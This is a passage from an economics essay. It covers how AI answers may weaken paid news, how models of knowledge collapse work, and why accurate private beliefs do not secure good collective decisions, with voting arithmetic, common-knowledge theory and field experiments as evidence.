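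*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) reaches a similar result even with truthful content, accurate AI answers and rational users. Visits also help to measure the quality of each source, so as people stop clicking, conventional search gets worse and more of them turn to AI. Chan's remedies include royalties to make up for the lost visits.

AI companies might pay their sources voluntarily. A single dominant company would have some reason to keep its sources in business, since it will need them next year. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that competing companies may lack this incentive, presumably because each gains by taking more from the sources while its rivals share the damage.

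However, AI also makes existing information easier to find and use, so each person can draw on more of it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare the stock of information to a pie. Everyone gets a larger slice at first, but the pie may then shrink, because news that spreads quickly is worth less to whoever gets it first. People could end up better or worse informed than before.

### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

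Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the AI model extends work he did with the economist Sanford Grossman. Their 1980 paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, models traders who choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Any trader can pay to learn something about the risky asset's return. Traders who have paid buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so those who haven't paid can infer the news from the price.

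If traders could learn everything from the price, nobody would pay the fee. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and some trader would gain by paying. The market therefore has no stable outcome. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to gather, because the people who gathered it would then earn no return on it.

The market can work if the price is noisy. Random changes in the supply of the asset also move the price, so traders who didn't pay for information can't be sure whether a high price reflects good news or low supply. The number who pay then settles at the point where traders do equally well either way. If there is more noise, more traders pay, just enough to keep the price as informative as before.

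In the market for news, AI's mistakes have the same effect as the noise. People who can't fully rely on an AI's answer still visit the source, so the source still gets paid. More accurate AI removes this reason to visit, even if it isn't good enough to do the reporter's job.

A trader who pays for research can profit from it before the price reflects the findings. Information that gives a similar head start, such as the house seller's early knowledge of the arsenic, should continue to be produced without outside support.

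### Information pollution and a tax on it

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet take the relative cost of lies as given. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, derive a similar cost gap from how content is produced. In their general-equilibrium model, producers, readers and a monopoly platform all respond to each other. Producers make content from AI and skilled labour. AI can easily replace people in making low-quality content, so the cost of that content drops sharply as AI gets cheaper. Wages still make up much of the cost of high-quality content, because AI can help a reporter but not replace one.

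The model has three market failures. Producers of low-quality content don't bear the harm it does to readers and to trust. The platform earns money from attention, so it may moderate too little and promote too much of this content. Readers check reports too little, because a reader who checks one makes signals of quality more reliable for everyone else but gets nothing in return.

For the first failure, they propose a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. The tax on a piece of low-quality content would equal the direct harm to the readers it reaches after moderation, plus the value of the trust it destroys. For the other two failures, they would require records of where content comes from and give platforms a legal duty to consider users' interests.

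In the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model, a tax on lies would raise $\theta$, the cost of a lie relative to the cost of truth. If $\theta$ rose from a fifth to a half, the share of readers who must be able to screen in order to eliminate lies would drop from 80 to 50 percent. A town where 60 percent can screen would go from having mostly lies to having none. Shared and private protection would complement each other here, because the tax would make the existing advisors sufficient.

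Zhang and Zhang offer thin evidence for the tax. In their computer simulation of 100 producers and 300 consumers, the tax alone raised welfare by 0.8 percent, and a combination of policies raised it by 2.3 percent. But they simulated the tax as an increase in the platform's share of revenue, which producers of good content also have to pay, so the simulation was a weak test of a tax on bad content. The combination also reduced pollution only from 0.774 to 0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1. A real tax, like the register of epistemic polluters, would need a trusted judge, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge the risk of censorship.

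The paper also argues that cheaper AI makes society worse off, which it calls the "paradox of AI progress". The simulation only partly supports this claim. Pollution rose from 0.568 to 0.954 when the price of AI fell from 1.4 to 0.6, but the correlation between the price of AI and welfare was only 0.167.

### Dropping the simplifying assumptions

Nobody has measured $\omega$, $\theta$ and $\lambda$ well enough to say which side of the threshold a real market is on, as the economist Wei Li points out in a published comment on the model, Li (2025), *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*. Li also thinks the model fits news better than science, where grants, patents and licences fund much of the work. This difference could shrink if people start getting most of their scientific knowledge through AI too.

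Readers in the model never pay for news, so it doesn't cover a household that buys a trade journal. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say only that there is broad agreement on the limits of subscriptions. Liu and Zhu fill part of this gap with a model in which producers charge for content and compete with an AI that combines information from many sources. In their model, an unreliable AI has no effect, but a somewhat better one makes producers cut their prices without taking readers away, so subscribers gain.

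In Liu and Zhu's model, once the AI is good enough to attract readers, the first to leave a source are those it suited least. The producer then has less reason to cover what everybody wants to know and more reason to cater to its remaining audience. In the town, a newspaper that lost its casual readers could survive on subscriptions, but it might print less about arsenic levels, which the whole town needs to know about, and more for people who have always disliked the council. The effect is weaker when there are many producers. In a version of the model where the AI learns from what producers publish, they have another reason to hold back widely useful information, because publishing it would improve the AI they compete with.

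The Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model also leaves out reputation, so lying does not hurt a producer later. They say that adding reputation might matter a great deal, and it would probably help the private side. An established newspaper has customers to lose, and Campante, Durante and colleagues found in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that worry about AI fakes can even bring it visits. But reputation restrains only producers who expect to be around later, and whoever forged the second water document can use a new name next time.

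The most important assumption for the household is that screening is free and perfect. Li would treat screening as something people choose and pay for, using tools that are sometimes wrong. Li adds that AI lets liars tailor messages to the people most likely to believe them, including some who would normally recognize a lie.

If screening costs anything, the market can't stay free of lies. When there are no lies, paying for an advisor that detects them is a waste of money, so people cancel their subscriptions until the share who can screen falls below the threshold and lies return. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, with lie detection in place of research on the risky asset.

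*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) studies feedback of this kind. In its model, producers choose whether to put effort into quality, and readers choose whether to put effort into finding good content. The market can settle at a point where just enough junk remains to make that search worthwhile, so easier screening means less junk for everyone. In one numerical example, 93 percent of producers put effort into quality although fewer than 4 percent of readers are selective. So few are enough because the earnings from two views make up for a producer's effort. This result is much more favorable to private protection than a threshold of 50 or 80 percent, and it suggests that the required share of selective readers depends heavily on how much effort quality takes compared with what producers earn.

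In the model, a market where no producer puts effort into quality and no reader is selective is always one of the stable outcomes. Readers have no reason to look for good content when nobody makes it, so producers have no reason to start. A household that buys a filter in such a market gets nothing for its money, and one household is too few to change what producers do. If quality pays well and screening is cheap, the market recovers from most starting points short of complete collapse. If quality pays badly, recovery requires many selective readers or many careful producers from the start. AI that takes visits away from producers makes quality pay less.

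## A model in which good private advice drains general knowledge

The producers in the previous section published information to earn money from advertising. Communities also learn much of what they know from people who find things out while solving their own problems and pass them on. A resident who wonders whether her tap water is safe may read about what arsenic does to the body, find out which laboratories do careful work, and tell her neighbours. If an AI advisor only tells her which filter to buy, she is just as safe, but her neighbours learn nothing.

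Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, general knowledge can disappear even though nobody lies and the AI gives honest advice of known accuracy.

### How the model works

People are grouped into "islands", such as towns or professions, and each island pools what its members learn. In every period, each person tries to estimate two numbers. The first is the same for everyone and represents general knowledge, such as how arsenic behaves in groundwater. The second differs from person to person, like the condition of one household's pipes. An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth.

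The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An estimate with precision $\tau$ is right with probability

$$G(\tau) = 2\Phi(\sqrt{\tau}) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68 percent chance of being right, and a precision of 4 gives 95 percent. (The letters in this section are unrelated to those in the previous one.)

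A person's expected payoff is

$$U = G(X)\,\Delta_G + G(X)\,G(Y)\,\Delta_X - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y = \sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A.$$

Here $X$ is the precision of the island's general knowledge, and $Y$ is the precision of what the person knows about their own situation. The term $\Delta_G$ is the value of getting only the general part right, and $\Delta_X$ is the extra value of getting both parts right. The person chooses an effort $e$, which lowers their payoff by $e^{\alpha}/\alpha$, where $\alpha > 1$. The precision $Y$ is the sum of the precision of what the person already knew ($\sigma^{-2}$), the precision they gain through effort ($\lambda_I$ per unit), and the precision of the AI's advice ($\tau_A$).

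In the model, getting only the personal part right is worth nothing. This is a strong assumption, because people can follow good advice about their tap water without understanding arsenic. It is easier to accept if general knowledge includes whatever the AI draws on. If nobody knew what arsenic does anymore, a perfect analysis of one household's pipes would not help the household or its advisor.

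People increase their effort until the last bit of it is just worth its cost:

$$\Delta_X\, G(X)\,\lambda_I\, g(Y) = e^{\alpha-1},$$

where $g$ is the slope of $G$. Better general knowledge raises the left side, so people make more effort when there is more to build on. Better advice raises $Y$, and since $g$ falls as $Y$ rises, people make less effort.

Effort also adds a little to the island's general knowledge, which changes from one period to the next according to

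$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2.$$

The size of the island is $I$, and $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces. The last term, $\Sigma^2$, measures how much the world changes each period, which makes old knowledge less useful. Each person's contribution to the pool is a positive externality. It is too small to affect their own payoff, so nobody takes it into account, and it shrinks when advice replaces effort.

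### Two steady states

The stock of general knowledge stays level if new learning replaces exactly what goes out of date, which requires

$$\lambda_G I e = \frac{\Sigma^2 X^2}{1-\Sigma^2 X}.$$

When the stock is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$. The effort people choose is proportional to $X$ raised to the power $\frac{1}{2(\alpha-1)}$, because $G(X)$ behaves like $\sqrt{X}$ there. The elasticity of effort, $1/(\alpha-1)$, is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than the effort needed as the stock shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to zero. If it is below 4, even a tiny stock grows.

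If the elasticity is above 4 and advice isn't too accurate, an island's stock of knowledge can settle at a high level or at zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate advice lowers the high level and raises the tipping point. The two meet at a critical accuracy, beyond which the stock falls to zero wherever it started.

The following illustrative numbers come from the model's equations with $\alpha = 1.1$, $\Delta_X = 1$, $\Delta_G = 0$, $\lambda_I = 20$, $\lambda_G I = 100$, $\sigma^{-2} = 0.5$ and $\Sigma^2 = 0.25$.

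| Precision of advice | High stock $X$ | Effort | General part right | Personal part right | Payoff | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 3.23 | 0.136 | 93% | 93% | 0.76 | 0.0002 |
| 1.8 | 2.64 | 0.051 | 90% | 93% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 | 1.96 | 0.019 | 84% | 93% | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 2.7 | 1.50 | 0.009 | 78% | 93% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 2.8 | none | 0 | 0% | 93% | 0 | none |

People get the personal part right about 93 percent of the time in every row, because they cut their effort almost exactly as fast as the advice improves. Their gain from the AI is mostly saved effort. Up to a precision of about 1.8, that saving outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Beyond that, there is little effort left to save, and each further loss of general knowledge reduces the payoff more. The high stock disappears at a precision of about 2.76, where the long-run payoff drops from 0.65 to zero.

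Because of the same free-rider problem, a household that foresaw this couldn't protect itself by cancelling its advisor. It would put in all the effort of learning, and the town's stock of general knowledge would hardly change.

### How much depends on the elasticity

The example assumes an elasticity of 10, so a 10 percent cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 65 percent. People with jobs and reputations to protect may respond much less. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this one of their main objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They point out that licences, legal liability and professional pride keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning, and that Acemoglu and his co-authors never measure the elasticity on which collapse depends.

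This objection is right about the tipping point, but a low elasticity doesn't remove the problem entirely. With an elasticity of 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the payoff is 0.89 without AI and 0.90 with advice of precision 5. At that precision, a person who does no learning is right about the personal part 98 percent of the time. At precision 10, that person is right 99.9 percent of the time, but the payoff drops to 0.78. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the payoff goes to zero in the inelastic case too as precision increases without limit. But the decline is gradual, and in this example it does serious harm only when the advice is nearly perfect.

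### AI that adds to general knowledge

In the basic model, AI tells people about their own situations and adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption looks increasingly unrealistic. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. In 2026, AI systems also solved major open problems in mathematics, and a new theorem is general knowledge in the model's sense even if an AI found it.

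Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In one extension, AI produces a fixed amount of new general knowledge each period, which they call synthetic data. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

In the illustrative example, people fare better than in the original model if AI also adds to general knowledge. Without AI, human effort adds 13.6 units of precision to the stock each period. Suppose advice of precision 5 eliminates practically all of that effort, but AI adds 1 unit each period. The stock settles at 1.56 and the payoff is 0.77, slightly higher than without AI. If AI adds 3 units, the payoff is 0.85, higher than any in the table. AI could therefore make up for the lost effort while contributing much less than people used to, because the first units of general knowledge are the most valuable and people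 no longer spend effort on learning.

The extension also holds AI's contribution to the stock of knowledge fixed while its advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow with accuracy, and the stock may then rise as advice gets better. Their assumption seems more realistic, since better reasoning probably improves both the advice and the contribution.

The strongest reply is that AI's contribution differs by subject. Acemoglu and his co-authors expect synthetic data to work best in areas where a machine can check the answers, such as formal proofs and games. A proof can't establish what is in the town's well this month. An AI could plan the sampling and analyse the results, but the town would still need fresh samples, and accurate private advice might leave fewer people interested in taking them.

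Other people could fill the gap. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model learns for their own immediate benefit. Real communities also include older experts, teachers and others whose main work is to pass on and check what the community knows, and personal advice doesn't weaken their motivation. Adding such people to the model has the same mathematical effect as adding synthetic data, so the zero-knowledge steady state disappears. But many of them need salaries, and a household with a good advisor may see little reason to help pay a toxicologist.

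In another extension, AI also helps the island pool what people learn, so that its effective size grows in proportion to $\exp(\eta\tau_A)$ when advice is very precise. The stock of general knowledge still vanishes as precision grows without limit if $\eta$ is below $\frac{1}{2(\alpha-1)}$. To prevent this, the effective size would have to grow roughly 150-fold for each extra unit of precision with the elasticity of 10 from the example, but only about 1.65-fold with an elasticity of 1.

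People might also choose what to learn, so a third extension makes each person's public contribution proportional to $e^{\beta}$, which raises the critical elasticity from 4 to $4/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, halving effort reduces the public contribution by only about 29 percent, and collapse requires an elasticity above 8. The mechanism fails completely only if $\beta$ is zero, when people contribute the same amount however little they learn for themselves.

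### Making advice less precise

One policy that follows from the model is to make AI advice less precise on purpose. A regulator would require developers to add random noise to personal recommendations to keep their precision at the payoff-maximising level (1.8 in the example).

If the stock has already fallen too far, a cap alone won't restore it. Under a cap of precision 1.8, the tipping point is 0.05, so if the island's stock is 0.03, knowledge keeps declining. If the regulator first suspends all advice, the tipping point falls to 0.0002. People go back to learning for themselves, and in this example the stock rises to about 1.5 in one period. The regulator can then allow advice of precision 1.8, and the stock rises to 2.64. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT institute that published the paper, describes this policy as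 a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap.

A cap would work only if it covered nearly everyone, and each person would gain by evading it. Kallel and El Louadi doubt a cap is feasible. Developers have no reason to make their own products worse, a country that imposed a cap alone would fall behind others, and accuracy is hard to define in law. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic.

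Two experiments bear on whether less precise advice helps the people who receive it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with advice from an AI. The recruiters tended to make less effort when the advice was very good, and experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people use an AI's help to judge whether statements were true. These participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too small to justify hiding any of the AI's information from them.

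The fact-checking result favors private advisors, but it is weaker evidence against the cap. The experiment measured how accurately each participant judged the statements, while the case for a cap depends on what other people would have learned from the participant's effort.

### Pooling what people learn

The other policy is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model, this always raises the payoff without requiring anyone to give up good advice. A better pool also makes individual effort more worthwhile, so people add more to it.

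The benefit grows slowly, however. Making the pool ten times as large in the example raises the critical precision from 2.76 to about 3.22. Someone who relied entirely on the AI would be right about their own situation 93 percent of the time at the old threshold and 95 percent at the new one. If advice keeps improving, better pooling delays collapse but can't prevent it unless something else adds to the stock.

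Using AI to pool knowledge has its own risk. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they listen to and with the output of an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. Suppose most people in the town who post online oppose the treatment plant. The AI learns mainly from them, other residents adopt some of its answer, and the next version of the AI is trained on their agreement as if it were new evidence. If the AI updates too quickly, no single way of weighting its training data improves learning across all plausible communities compared with having no AI. Separate AI systems trained on local or specialised sources improve learning, because an error in one doesn't spread to the rest. Replacing them with a single general system makes beliefs worse on at least one topic.

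### What would count against the mechanism

The model shows that general knowledge can disappear without any lies, bad advice or foolish decisions if people learn mainly for their own benefit and nothing else replenishes it. It can't show how close any real community is to that outcome, because figures such as the critical elasticity of 4 come from the model's particular formulas for costs and errors.

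Experiments support one step in the model, that people learn less when AI does the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the control group on practice problems, but 17 percent worse in an exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment with 168 participants, in which people who had used AI solved fewer problems and skipped more after losing access to it. Neither experiment measured whether anyone else lost knowledge as a result.

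Kallel and El Louadi list four observations that would seriously undermine the mechanism. One is that public contributions hold steady in fields where people use AI heavily. A fall in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fits the model, but people may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, so a proper test has to include those places too.

People might also put the effort they save into harder problems that produce more general knowledge. A laboratory technician who no longer writes routine reports could start compiling the district's illness records. Studies of workers using AI find that they get more done, but don't show whether the public learns more as a result. If this shift turned out to be common, it would be the best evidence for leaving private advice alone.

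The argument would also fail if AI added general knowledge at least as fast as it displaced human contributions. That would be more than enough to protect people's own welfare, since a fourteenth of the human contribution was sufficient in the example above.

The last item on the list is AI advice that stays good for a long time in heavily affected fields. This would count against Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version of the model, in which advice gets worse as general knowledge declines, but it wouldn't refute the original, which holds the accuracy of advice fixed. If advice does get worse, the decline may partly correct itself. In *Generative AI and Data Quality*, a 2026 model calibrated to evidence on AI training, falling data quality makes AI less productive and brings back some of the workers it had displaced.

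Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how effort responds by comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. They would track how much active contributors share and how many people stop contributing, and they expect the number who stop to matter more for collapse. The result could not be compared directly with the threshold of 4, which concerns how effort responds to its reward rather than to the arrival of AI. It would also cover only the first few years, before schools, employers and professional bodies had changed what they expect people to know without help.

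## Why accurate private beliefs do not secure good collective decisions

Suppose reporters still get paid, general knowledge survives, and the household's advisor correctly tells it that the well contains arsenic. The household still has only one vote on the treatment plant. It also depends on people who may know the truth but will act on it only if they expect others to do the same.

### The arithmetic of a vote

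The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes how often a majority gets a yes-or-no question right. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority in a large electorate is almost sure to be wrong.

Give the town 10,001 households with one vote each. One household in ten has an advisor and votes correctly 95 percent of the time. The forged document has misled the others a little more often than not, so they vote correctly 44 percent of the time. The expected share of correct votes is then

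$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.44 = 0.491.$$

On average, the correct side gets 49.1 percent of the vote, less than one point short of a majority. But chance rarely shifts the result of so large a vote by even that much, so the town decides correctly only about 3 percent of the time.

| Households with an advisor | Expected share of correct votes | Chance that the town decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
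| 0% | 44.0% | practically none |
| 10% | 49.1% | 3% |
| 12% | 50.1% | 60% |
| 13% | 50.6% | 91% |
| 15% | 51.7% | over 99.9% |

Private protection can work without the advisors reaching most of the town. The other voters' mistakes largely cancel out, so a well-informed minority of about 12 percent is enough to decide the vote. The share needed depends on how badly the others have been misled, and rises to 31 percent if they vote correctly only 30 percent of the time.

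The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance, and the same reasoning applies to buying an advisor. Suppose the right decision is worth $1,000 to each household. With 10 percent of households protected, the other votes tie about 0.14 percent of the time. An advisor raises a household's chance of voting correctly from 44 to 95 percent, so it is worth about 70 cents to that household as a voter. Yet if another 500 households bought one, raising the protected share to 15 percent, the town as a whole would gain about $9.7 million, or more than $19,000 per advisor.

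Private purchases can inform collective decisions, because people who buy an advisor to check their own tap water also get its voting advice free. This works for a question like arsenic, which matters both to their households and to their votes, but less well for one like the council's pension debts, which few people have any private reason to look into.

Other people's beliefs also affect the household through markets and officials. A seller who knows that a house has clean water will still get a low price for it if buyers think otherwise. If the health inspector believes the forged document, the school's taps stay open even if the household knows the document is false.

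### When everyone asks the same advisor

Condorcet assumed that voters err independently. If all 10,001 households follow one advisor that is right 95 percent of the time, the majority is right no more often than a single household. If the town splits evenly among three equally accurate advisors that err independently, the majority is right 99.3 percent of the time.

For this town, one shared advisor would still be much better than 3 percent. But the whole town would share any mistake the advisor made, and nobody would have a second source that might reveal it. Using different brands of advisor doesn't solve this if they were trained on the same text and draw on the same documents.

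Forgeries also make people's errors correlated, which changes the arithmetic above. Suppose the forged document has an even chance of catching on. If it does, unprotected households vote correctly 30 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, 58 percent. The average is still 44 percent. With 10 percent of households protected, the town now decides correctly whenever the forgery doesn't catch on, so about half the time instead of 3 percent. But raising the protected share to 12 or 15 percent no longer helps. The town needs 31 percent of households protected to decide correctly when the forgery catches on.

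### Knowing what other people know

A voter can vote correctly whatever the neighbours do, but many other choices are harder to make alone. A council member may be willing to back an unpopular plant only if other members do too. A depositor who knows the bank is sound may still be wise to withdraw money if other depositors are about to panic. In such cases, people need to know what others will do, which depends partly on what those others know.

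The philosopher David Lewis put common knowledge at the centre of this problem in his 1969 book *Convention*. People drive on the right because they expect other drivers to, and each knows that the others expect it too. The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a formal definition in 1976. An event is public if it can't happen without everyone knowing that it has happened, and a fact is common knowledge if a public event that implies it has taken place. An announcement comes close to being a public event when everyone in the room can see everyone else listening.

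Aumann also proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. In principle, then, two neighbours with good advisors could settle the question of the well just by sharing their conclusions, as long as the advisors began with the same assumptions.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that, in theory, having almost common knowledge can be no better than having very little. In a simplified version, two council members, Ruth and Omar, can each speak up for the treatment plant or stay silent. A member who stays silent gets 0. If the well is contaminated and both speak up, each gains 2. Anyone who speaks up alone, or about a clean well, loses 3. The well is clean with probability 0.6, and only Ruth sees the laboratory result. If it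 shows contamination, her computer emails Omar's, his automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email is lost. Each email has a 10 percent chance of being lost.

1. If the well is clean, Ruth stays silent.
2. If Omar receives nothing, either the well is clean (probability 0.6) or the first email went astray (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). It is probably clean, so Omar stays silent.
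3. Suppose Ruth knows that the well is contaminated but gets no confirmation. Either her email went astray (0.1), in which case Omar is silent, or it arrived and the confirmation went astray (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Omar is silent is therefore at least 53 percent. Speaking up would bring Ruth at most 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 3, or about −0.63, so she stays silent.
4. Suppose Omar receives one email, confirms it and hears nothing more. By the same calculation, his confirmation probably went astray, which leaves Ruth in the position of step 3. So Omar stays silent too.

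The same argument applies however many emails they exchange. After twenty, each knows that the well is contaminated, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but neither will speak. If Ruth had read the result aloud with Omar in the room, both could have spoken up safely.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain public ceremonies. When a new king toured medieval England, his subjects learned who was king and could see that everyone else was learning it too. A prominent advertisement for a new technical standard works similarly, because buyers want to know that other buyers have seen it.

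### Whether people need common knowledge at all

The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks this line of explanation is mistaken. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, he points out that Ruth and Omar would look silly if they had to explain afterwards that twenty emails weren't quite enough. To act sensibly, each only has to believe that the other will act. If an angel truthfully told each that the other would speak up, both could go ahead, even if neither knew that the angel had visited the other.

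Lederman adds that the game depends on unusual payoffs, since the loss from acting alone must exceed the gain from acting together. If success were worth 4 to Ruth and Omar instead of 2, Ruth could reasonably speak up without confirmation, provided she expected Omar to act on a single email. In everyday life, failed coordination usually does little harm, and people have learned that others tend to act after a message or two.

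His argument uses an imaginary game show. Two contestants, who aren't allowed to communicate, look at a small tree. If it is taller than 6 inches and both press a button, they win $1,000,000, but a contestant who presses alone pays $10,000. The tree is 5 feet 10 inches tall, so both should press. But suppose each can judge the tree's height only to within 6 inches, and the other's estimate only to within 1 inch. A contestant whose estimate is exactly right knows that the tree is at least 5 feet 4 inches tall. She knows that her partner knows it is at least 5 feet 3, and that he knows that she knows it is at least 5 feet 2. Each further level lowers the guaranteed height by an inch, and it falls to 6 inches before the sixtieth level. It is therefore not common knowledge that the tree is taller than 6 inches, even though both contestants can see that it is.

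This seems right about infinite hierarchies, but it weakens the case for public information much less. Lederman accepts that people coordinate less often in the email game than when information is public, and suggests that Chwe could say the king's tour gave more people more levels of knowledge about each other. The household in the town also needs only some good reason to expect its neighbours to act, not infinitely many levels of knowledge. Knowing the arsenic figure doesn't give it such a reason.

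De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied how people form such expectations. They gave participants stories in which, for example, two neighbours see a car crash, either in each other's presence or without both knowing that the other knows. When the neighbours had seen the crash together, participants were 88 percent confident that the neighbours knew about it and 73 percent confident about beliefs nested six levels deep. Asked whether nested beliefs of any depth would be justified, 63 percent said yes for the crash seen together, compared with 23 percent when only one neighbour knew that the other had seen it. People therefore seem to treat public events as special. But the study measured what participants thought the characters believed, not what anyone would do. De Freitas and colleagues note that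 a public event might also prompt people to act together without such reasoning, much as a full moon prompts corals to spawn.

### Public signals that do harm

If people want to match each other, they may pay too much attention to whatever everyone has seen. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin built a model of this in 2002. Each person wants to act in line with the truth and also in line with everyone else, and $r$ is the weight on matching others. Everyone sees the same public signal, with precision $p$, and each also has a private signal of their own, with precision $q$. (Precision is again 1 divided by the variance of the error.) In equilibrium, the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth is

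$$\frac{p + q(1-r)^2}{\left(p + q(1-r)\right)^2}.$$

If people have private signals of precision 10 and place a weight of 0.75 on matching others, their average squared error without a public signal is 0.10. Adding a poor public signal of precision 1 raises the error to 0.13, because people give that signal 29 percent of the weight when its accuracy justifies only 9 percent. A public signal of precision 5 leaves the error at 0.10, and one of precision 10 reduces it to 0.07.

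The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that public information, at least from a body such as a central bank, is seldom that much worse than private information. This is a good reply for central banks, but it may become weaker as AI advisors improve, because better private signals raise the standard that a public signal has to meet. Public signals can also coordinate people on terrible things. Economic historians have found that radio helped organise support for the Nazis and the genocide in Rwanda.

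### Experiments with public and private information

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a higher profit that they would get only if the partner made the same choice. Some participants learned the payoffs privately, some through a messenger who told both partners, and some from a loudspeaker. The four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. More participants risked working with a partner when they had common knowledge.

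In a 2019 replication with 247 people, 39 percent chose to work together at the lowest level of knowledge, 43 and 55 percent at the next two levels, and 70 percent with common knowledge. Public information clearly helped, but the gradual rise fits Lederman's view at least as well as Rubinstein's, since nothing short of common knowledge is enough for players to work together in Rubinstein's game.

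Correcting what people believe about each other is sometimes enough to change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. About 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Of the men who were told, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

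Here a mistaken idea of what other men thought had held the men back, rather than their own views. The result also supports private advisors, because the men received the figure individually and not through a public announcement. An advisor that surveyed the neighbours and reported honestly could do the same for a household, if the neighbours were willing to answer.

Field experiments on elections have given more mixed results. *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter for electoral accountability?* (Arias, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of public against private delivery, conducted in 678 Mexican electoral precincts before the 2015 municipal elections. In 400 of the precincts, residents received leaflets reporting how much infrastructure money the local government had misspent. In half of those 400, someone also walked the streets with a loudspeaker,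 announcing that the neighbours were getting the leaflet too.

Unexpectedly, the leaflets helped the party in power, apparently because voters had feared worse. Its share of registered voters was 2.0 points higher in precincts that got only leaflets, and 0.7 points higher in those that also got the loudspeaker, than in precincts that got no leaflets. The loudspeaker was meant to magnify the leaflets' effect. A direct comparison of the two groups put its effect at −1.2 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.8 to +0.4), so the researchers could rule out a substantial boost. They cite an experiment in India in which telling voters that many others had received the same information also made no difference.

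This counts against the idea that one can simply add publicness to a message. It is weaker evidence about common knowledge, because the loudspeaker produced little of it. Only about 9 percent of the people surveyed in precincts with the loudspeaker remembered hearing one, compared with 3 percent in precincts that got no leaflets. People's estimates of how many neighbours had received the leaflet were only slightly higher with the loudspeaker than without.

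Another analysis of the same experiment found signs that voters coordinated through their families. Arias, Balán and colleagues (2019), in *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability*, used shared surnames among welfare recipients to measure family ties in 296 mostly rural precincts. The leaflets raised the governing party's share of the votes cast by 3.8 points on average, but each standard deviation of extra connectedness reduced that gain by 2.3 to 3.4 points. If relatives had only passed on the news, the gain should have been larger where family ties were dense. Most voters still considered the main challenger more honest, so the most likely explanation is that talking about the leaflet helped relatives unite behind the challenger. However, family ties were not randomly assigned, and close-knit villages may differ in other ways.

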